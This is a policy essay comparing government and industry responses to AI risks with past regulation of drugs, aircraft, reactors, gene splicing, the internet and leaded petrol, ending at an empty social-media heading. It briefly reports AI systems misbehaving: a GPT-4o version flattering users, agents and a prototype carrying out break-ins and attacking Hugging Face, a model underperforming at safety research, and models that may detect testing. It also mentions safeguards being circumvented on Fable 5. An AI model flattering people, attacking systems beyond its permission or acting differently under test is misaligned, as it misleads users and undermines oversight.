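On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected defenders of important software. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration acted much more forcefully, using Commerce Department export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

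According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the flaw fixed and the model back on sale as soon as possible.

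Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public got Fable 5 back the next day. The response was very quick by the usual measures, taking three days from release to withdrawal and another 18 to a repair.

It is much less clear that the withdrawal was right. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they are right, the order was mostly a needless delay. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary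 programming, so some of the disruption continued after the order ended.

Commerce used a poorly suited legal tool, an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an export, since they never see the model's weights. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

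The episode also made the new framework look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers could hardly refuse such requests after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A 12-day delay may be reasonable if it allows a useful safety check, but outsiders cannot tell whether one took place.

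Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October the public still did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The secrecy matters partly because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply-chain risk in March. Published criteria would have let people check the motive for the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that nobody could easily tell whether the order came from concern about safety or dislike of the company.

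Using an existing power can also be slow. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission needs evidence before it can penalise anyone, so it decides much more slowly than Commerce did. However, this gives a company a better chance to answer the case against it.

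### Firms correcting themselves

A firm can change its own product without anyone's permission, so it can sometimes respond within days. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o three days after its rollout, once users had complained.

Firms have been slower when the people affected could not see the fault. OpenAI let its agents' tests continue, with interruptions, for weeks after the first warning signs in late May 2026. Google did not disclose Gemini's May break-ins until September, and OpenAI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research 76 days after its researchers first complained.

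Some of these delays were easier to avoid than others. OpenAI could have stopped its agents in May at little loss to anyone outside the company. Finding out why Astra underperformed was a research problem, so no official could have guaranteed an answer by setting a deadline. Publishing a warning would have been quick in either case, but a firm has less reason to hurry with a warning than with a repair that its customers are demanding.

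The Fable 5 repair is hard to credit to market competition. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and might have left it for a routine update. It built the new filter in under three weeks while a government order kept its best public model off sale. A regulator that controls access to customers can make a firm act as fast as it is able to, though this flaw may not have warranted the urgency.

### How much AI changes in the meantime

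Whether a response comes too late depends on how quickly AI improves. METR tracks this by giving AI agents software tasks and recording how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR (2026) reports that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Progress has been faster recently. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR estimates of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every four and a half to five months. But METR's range for the newer model is 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about three and a half to five and a half months.

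If task length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) during the t months a response takes. The table gives this factor for doubling times of seven and four months.

| Response | Time | Growth at 7 months | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5, from release to order | 3 days | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| Anthropic's repair, from the order to its lifting | 18 days | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
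| June executive order, from Mythos Preview to signature | 8 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| US agency rule, from first notice to final text (median) | 13 months | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| US rule with large economic effects, from agenda to final text | 2.5 years | 20 times | 180 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 3 years 3 months | 49 times | 900 times |

The legal times start at a proposal, so they leave out the delay between the first evidence of a problem and that proposal. The growth figures may not carry over to most real work, because METR's tasks are tidier and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real tasks its models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests.

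A rule also does not go out of date in proportion to the length of the tasks AI can complete. A duty to check a hiring system for bias makes as much sense for a model that can work for 12 hours as for one that can work for four minutes. Rules tied to a technical measure, such as the computing power used in training, go out of date much faster. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends using that measure only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, and giving the regulator authority to update its criteria.

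Changes in AI capability are getting harder to detect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because experts must be paid to spend days on each one. In January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Officials who wait for a precise measurement before acting will have to wait longer with each new generation of models.

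### Which delays are worth shortening

Governments are slow to write laws, but they can usually act quickly under laws they already have. The Commerce Department acted within three days because Congress had passed the export statute years earlier. The European Union took more than three years to put a law into force because it was creating new powers. A legislature that gives a regulator a power before an emergency therefore removes the slowest step from the response.

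Some of the slowness was useful. If the European Union had adopted the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, it would have had a new law without specific duties for the developers of general-purpose models just as ChatGPT appeared. The extra time helped because lawmakers learned something and changed the text. By contrast, an aviation rule does not improve when an agency takes five years to begin work on it. In a worse case, the US workplace safety agency took more than 19 years to finalise its rule on silica dust, which scars workers' lungs.

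A short check before an emergency order can also prevent a mistake, and we can work out roughly when it is worth the risk. Suppose a reported flaw has a probability p of being serious. If it is, the product does $50 million more harm than good each day it stays on sale. If it is not, taking the product off sale forgoes $10 million a day. A test that settles the question takes two days. Waiting for the result has an expected cost of $100 million × p. Withdrawing the product first, and restoring it if the test clears it, costs $20 million × (1 − p). Immediate withdrawal is better when

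100p > 20(1 − p),

which means a chance above about 17 per cent. But if a mistaken withdrawal lasts 18 days, as the controls on Fable 5 did, it forgoes $180 million, and the chance has to exceed 64 per cent. A government that can end an order quickly is therefore justified in issuing one on much weaker evidence.

The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. Requiring ongoing harm would probably have prevented that shutdown, but it would also prevent officials from acting against a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone. Requiring a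 finding of likely harm and limiting orders to a few days would suit AI better.

A developer that holds the evidence can cooperate slowly and wait for an emergency order to expire. The time limit would have to pause until the firm hands over the test results officials request. According to the Atlantic Council article, companies may stop sharing information voluntarily before any emergency if what they share can trigger an order against them. The law therefore has to require them to share this information.

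Deadlines also speed up governments, though not consistently. Europe's lawmakers finished their amendment just before the high-risk duties would have begun, and US officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework close to the date in the executive order. The aviation agency, however, often did not respond as promptly to Congress's instructions. Fast decisions also require people who can run the tests. The Atlantic Council article proposes giving that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates frontier models. But the unit has no authority to restrict a model, too little money and no confirmed director.

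## Technologies that needed approval first: medicines, aircraft, reactors and gene splicing

No government has yet made developers prove that a frontier model is safe before they sell it. Governments have long demanded such proof from drug companies, aircraft makers and the owners of nuclear reactors, and a committee of American scientists once decided which gene-splicing experiments could go ahead. These bodies prevented some disasters and missed others, and they slowed the technologies they oversaw by very different amounts.

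### Thalidomide and the reviewer who said no

A 1938 law required an American company to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she found the evidence inadequate and refused approval despite constant pressure from the company.

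Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and it harmed more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Many had severely shortened limbs. Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, identified the cause in 1961.

Kelsey prevented a disaster without discovering that thalidomide caused birth defects. She saw that the company's evidence was poor, and her doubts grew in February 1961 when she read a doctor's letter about nerve damage in his patients, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The birth defects came to light only because women in other countries took the drug. If every country had waited, animal tests might not have revealed them, because researchers traditionally used mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys.

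Her authority also had a gap. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, companies routinely sent unapproved drugs to doctors to try on their patients, and some American women received thalidomide that way. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to show the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people, prove in controlled trials that it worked, wait for explicit approval, and report any harm that appeared later.

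Charles Hooper and David Henderson think Congress drew the wrong lesson. Their article for the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the US market. In excerpts in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson call the law a second, worse tragedy, because it led companies to develop fewer good drugs. They have a point about the requirement to prove effectiveness, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. But the controls on human testing and the duty to report harm did address what had gone wrong.

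### How much innovation the 1962 law cost

Companies introduced an average of 42 wholly new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's counts, which Stanford University teaching notes reproduce. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used earlier trends in demand to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, and blamed the law for the whole shortfall. He then compared the benefits patients lost with the money they saved by not buying useless drugs, and found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

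Other things changed besides the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, safety tests had become more elaborate, and researchers may have already found the drugs that were easiest to find. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

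In their fuller estimates, the law multiplied the cost per new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. Consistent with this, Britain's research productivity fell faster than America's after Britain tightened its own rules in 1971. Peltzman was therefore right that the law slowed innovation a great deal, but he overstated how much of the slowdown it caused.

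He also wrote that consumers' losses from ineffective drugs, or from unsafe drugs marketed hastily, seemed trivial compared with the gains from innovation. That may be true of an ordinary year, but a few such years are a poor guide to how often a drug like thalidomide would appear.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often use unapproved ones that may be unsafe or useless. A regulator that counts only the risks of the product it is reviewing will miss this harm.

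### How strict a drug trial should be

Trials usually aim for at most a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug passes. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether one threshold makes sense for every disease. Suppose half of the drugs tested work. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per future patient is

½(aF + sR),

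where F is the chance that a useless drug passes, R is the chance that a good drug fails, a is the harm from side effects, and s is the severity of the disease. Making the test stricter lowers F but raises R. Enrolling more patients can lower both, but it takes longer and exposes more people to a drug that may be useless.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets *a* at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where death counts as 1. It calculates *s* from the deaths and disability each disease causes, then finds the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

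| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives threshold ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 figures, the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five. The FDA's critics could therefore be right that it is too cautious about some diseases and too lax about others.

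The highest thresholds depend on generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that a rejected good drug would have removed all the harm the disease does. If it would have removed only a tenth, the same method gives a best threshold of about 4 per cent for pancreatic cancer. The answer is similar if only one tested drug in ten works. The figure for side effects is an average, so a regulator cannot use the method to work out how to guard against another thalidomide.

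The FDA has become more open to Bayesian statistics. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft guidance on trials that draw on outside evidence or stop early once the answer is clear. In return, companies have to do more work beforehand to show how their trial design would perform.

Approval still misses some dangers. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) discusses recalled drugs, including the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed the analysis, but the finding is a reason to be careful with deadlines that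 push a regulator to decide.

### When regulators can safely relax

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on when to loosen approval, because the FDA has moved some types of device to lighter rules and kept similar types under the stricter ones. A device in the strictest class generally needs clinical evidence, which costs about $75 million on average. For the middle class of devices, the maker usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and the lowest class generally requires only registration.

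Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device before and after they moved to a less strict regulatory class. When a type moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 per cent, with no statistically significant increase in serious injuries and other adverse events. When a type moved from the middle class to the lowest, adverse events declined and procedures using the devices became 32 per cent cheaper.

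Liability may explain why safety improved. Companies that met the FDA's stricter rules could cite their compliance as a defence in court. Under the lightest rules they lost this defence, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved mainly at large firms, which could not escape damages by going bankrupt.

The study covers established devices, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can increase risk. The safety results for the strictest class are also uncertain. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the adverse-event results in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

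### Aircraft: learning from every crash

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and it can later ground every plane of that design. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It is an assessing panel with unusually strong powers to demand evidence, but it cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which lets investigators concentrate on causes.

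Aviation needed reports of near misses as well as investigations of crashes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that licensed them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has since collected more than two million reports.

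Flying became far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a roughly 39-fold improvement. Regulators cannot take all the credit, since engines, radar and flight simulators also improved and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But strict approval can coexist with fierce competition, because flying kept getting safer after US airlines began competing freely on fares and routes in 1978.

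Approval did slow aircraft development. A new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years to certify. The effect was probably worst for small private planes, many of which still use designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits as well as certification. In 2016 the FAA replaced many of its detailed design rules for small planes with broader safety standards, which gave manufacturers more choice in how to meet them.

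The Boeing 737 MAX showed how approval can fail when the regulator depends on the company. Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and wanted a new plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It added software that could push the nose down automatically, even on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

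Many of the people who checked the plane for the FAA were Boeing employees, under a system of delegation that Congress had encouraged. The FAA's acting head later said the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all such work itself. Delegation was therefore partly a way to save money, though it also gave the FAA access to engineers who knew the plane.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when dozens of other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

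Competition helped create the danger, and the approving body failed to stop it. But the crashes were impossible to hide, independent investigators could examine the wreckage and flight data, and foreign regulators could act without waiting for the United States.

### Reactors: an accident that had almost happened before

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. An indicator light led the operators to think, wrongly, that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The building contained most of the radiation, so people nearby received very small doses.

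The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about the Ohio incident too. As with the TWA crash, somebody had already found the pitfall, but the warning never reached the people who needed it, in this case the operators in Pennsylvania.

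A presidential commission criticised the regulator for concentrating on equipment and neglecting the people who ran it. The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every US plant about every two years. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating, and chief executives learn how their rivals scored. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Companies accepted this because an accident at one plant could close every plant. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s.

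The private inspectors still needed a public regulator to back them. INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the commission found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

It is much harder to determine how much regulation contributed to the industry's stagnation. The cost of building a US reactor rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Critics also blame the principle that radiation should be as low as reasonably achievable. When nuclear power becomes cheaper, more precautions seem reasonable, and paying for them can use up the savings.

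Other evidence points to causes besides regulation. Growth in demand for electricity slowed after 1973, interest rates rose, and US utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, before the accident. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New rules could have caused some of that increase by creating work for engineers and supervisors, but so could poor management. Two recent reactors in Georgia received their licence in 2012 and still cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Their builders had started with unfinished plans, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

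The Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably made US reactors safer, but it probably also contributed to far fewer being built, which may have added to the deaths from coal power. In 2024 Congress told the commission not to unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

### Gene splicing: strict rules that became looser

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could threaten public health. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, the first kind could spread resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second put genes from tumour-causing and other animal viruses into DNA that can copy itself.

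Some scientists had already objected that caution would slow research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at a 1973 meeting that precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer, so scientists should accept some risk.

The pause had no legal force, but scientists appear to have observed it. It lasted until February 1975, when biologists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if researchers designed them with containment that matched the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Researchers could use sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, or both.

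The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, had set up a committee to turn such principles into rules. Its guidelines of 1976 banned some experiments and sorted others into four levels of laboratory security. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their funding. NIH also tested the danger directly by exposing mice in a maximum-security laboratory to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The committee relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by 1982 its work was winding down because laboratory research had proved generally safe (*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

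The rules did cause delays, some of them not sensible. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a military laboratory in England because it could not get access to a secure enough one at home. The start-up Genentech was the first to make human insulin in bacteria. It had built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not restrict in the same way, and as a private company it did not have to follow the rules anyway.

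With hindsight, the early rules were stricter than necessary, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the full pause lasted only about seven months, and the FDA approved insulin from bacteria in 1982. That seems a modest delay for settling a question that nobody could answer in 1974. The committee raised its limit as evidence of safety came in, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model recommends.

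It did less well with human gene therapy, which it took on in the 1980s. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999, officials checked earlier trials that had used the same kind of virus. NIH rules required researchers to report serious adverse events promptly, but they had done so for only 39 of 691.

Voluntary restraint also worked partly because the scientists had little reason to cheat. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after Asilomar. Governments backed the treaty, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme.

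### How far frontier models resemble these cases

Approval worked best when the regulator knew exactly what it was approving. Every thalidomide tablet contained the same drug, and a certified aircraft keeps its design unless the maker reports a change. A frontier model's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools, and developers update their models often. An approval of GPT-4o in early April 2025 would not have covered the version that flattered its users at the end of the month. A regulator could require a new review for large changes, but it can easily miss one, as the change to the 737 MAX's software shows.

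Failures were also fairly easy to recognise. A crash is obvious, and researchers can count deaths in a drug trial. Some AI dangers can be measured too, such as how often a model attacks a system it was told to leave alone, but there is no agreed measure for others, such as people losing skills. Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested.

Reporting is perhaps the easiest feature to copy. The near misses before the TWA crash and Three Mile Island resemble Anthropic's break-ins, which the company looked for only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. AI engineers could pass on such warnings through a confidential system even before there is agreement on how to approve models. The gene therapy trials suggest that somebody would also need to check whether people were reporting.

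*Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval for frontier AI but similarly recommends that governments build the necessary foundations first. Amodei has since proposed an aviation-style system for frontier models. Aviation regulators, however, draw on a century of accidents that investigators could examine one by one.

Delay can also protect people less from AI than it did from thalidomide. Americans were safe from the drug while Kelsey waited, because few could get it. People who cannot use a new model may turn to one with downloadable weights and weaker safeguards, much as Mulligan's patients turned to unapproved treatments.

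Gene splicing is the closest precedent for setting the pace of AI, because the NIH committee controlled dangerous experiments as well as finished products. A similar committee for AI could therefore oversee internal prototypes, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. It would need legal powers, though, because the NIH committee's power over scientists came from public funding, and AI companies mostly spend their own money.

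Safety evidence also stayed valid longer in biology than it would in AI. Once researchers had shown that a weakened laboratory bacterium was safe, the committee could permanently relax the rules. A test of one frontier model is much weaker evidence about the next, more capable one, so a committee for AI would have to repeat its experiments with each generation, while easing the rules for older models as people learned how they fail.

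## Technologies released first: the internet, leaded petrol and social media

People could offer a website, a petrol additive or a social media feed to the public without needing approval first. Firms fixed some of the resulting harms within a few years because their customers noticed them. Other harms, including those from leaded petrol, lasted for decades. A panel of experts looked at the danger of leaded petrol early and advised against a ban.

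### The commercial internet

In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy removed other posts and so behaved like a publisher. Services that never looked at what their users wrote faced less legal risk. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996 with Section 230, which generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts and protects it when it removes some of them in good faith.

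People often describe Section 230 as a gift to the industry, but it also removed a penalty for looking for harm.

In 1997 the White House published a framework for online commerce under which the private sector would lead. President Clinton told federal agencies to encourage industry self-regulation where appropriate (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

Victims were often the first to see the internet's harms. In April 1995 an anonymous user of AOL, an online service, posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Zeran told AOL, but new posts kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for the posts, even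 after he had warned it. Congress made no major exception to the law until 2018, when it allowed some claims about sex trafficking.

Spam went differently. It annoyed the customers of email providers, who competed to filter it out.

The internet's benefits are very large, though hard to measure because many of its services are free. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up a service for a year. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $322 for social media. These figures are rough because few people have tried living without a search engine.

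It is harder to say how much of this resulted from light regulation. The White House framework itself acknowledged that government had helped finance the early internet. American regulators had forced telephone companies to let customers connect their own equipment, including modems. The United States also had plentiful venture capital and a huge domestic market. China built very large internet companies under strict censorship, though it also kept out many of their foreign rivals.

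Section 230 may also have mattered less than a comparison with full liability suggests. If Congress repealed it, the constitutional right to free speech might still block some of the same lawsuits, though probably fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021).

Early control of the internet could have done a lot of harm or fairly little, depending on its form. Minitel, a network run by France's state telephone monopoly, is a partial comparison. It put millions of people online years before the web existed. Private firms sold services on it, but the monopoly controlled the network and the terminals, and the system changed little before it closed in 2012. If Americans had needed permission to open each website, they would probably have lost far more than they gained.

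A duty to remove illegal posts after a warning would have been much milder. The European Union adopted roughly that approach in 2000, and it might have helped Zeran. But a cautious service may remove lawful posts whenever somebody complains.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, drivers complained of engine knock, a rattling noise that fuel makes when it ignites at the wrong moment. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. The company rushed it to market even though people already knew lead was poisonous, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*.

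The first official warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale in February 1923. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that in October 1922 William Clark of the US Public Health Service called the lead additive "a serious menace to the public health". In 1924, refinery workers who handled the concentrated additive became violently insane and died, five of them at a single plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states then stopped sales.

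The industry defended its product by claiming there was no alternative. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, this was false. General Motors' own researchers had already run engines on blends containing alcohol, which also prevented knock but which the company could not patent.

In a speech in April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson foresaw that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He thought the country had to choose between following scientific experts and letting commercial interests put profit before everything else.

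The government did consult scientific experts. The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, the country's chief public health officer, appointed a committee of seven scientists. That October, investigators examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, some of whom had worked with leaded petrol for up to two years. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were then "no good grounds" for a ban, as long as proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. The U.S. Public Health Service published the full investigation that June as *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

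The committee had reasons for its decision besides industry pressure. It reasoned that the refinery deaths involved the concentrated additive and were weak evidence about the diluted fuel. Most of the men in the study looked healthy. Many had tiny spots in their blood cells, but doctors did not yet recognise these as a warning sign and had no test for lead in blood, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. The committee also warned that wider and longer use might do damage it had not seen, and strongly recommended further independent research.

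The worst failure was probably that nobody acted on that recommendation. The committee had about seven months to look for a disease that takes years to develop, and it studied working men, while the greatest danger was to small children. Its answer was reasonable as a provisional one, but it became permanent because no public body had the job of checking it again.

For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, whose threshold for safe exposure Collingridge later criticised, was medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside Kehoe's field, challenged this view. He had needed uncontaminated samples to work out the age of the Earth, and he kept finding lead everywhere. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount.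 By then almost everyone breathed the fumes, so doctors had no unexposed group to compare their patients with, and researchers had to look for a baseline in ancient ice and old bones.

The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed the first federal health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, almost 50 years after Clark's warning. Few scientists would back it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, because it contradicted conventional wisdom and few published studies supported it. The agency argued that the law let it act without irrefutable proof of harm, and a court agreed in 1976. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes.

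As refiners cut the lead in petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The evidence that finally convinced many people therefore came from withdrawing the product. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive caused lower intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults.

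Controlling lead in petrol early would have meant more expensive fuel or less efficient engines for drivers. But cars were still few in 1925, and refiners had not yet designed their plants around lead. When the Environmental Protection Agency cut its lead limit by about 90 per cent in 1985, it expected the benefits to be several times the cost, even though the whole industry by then depended on the additive.

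### Social media

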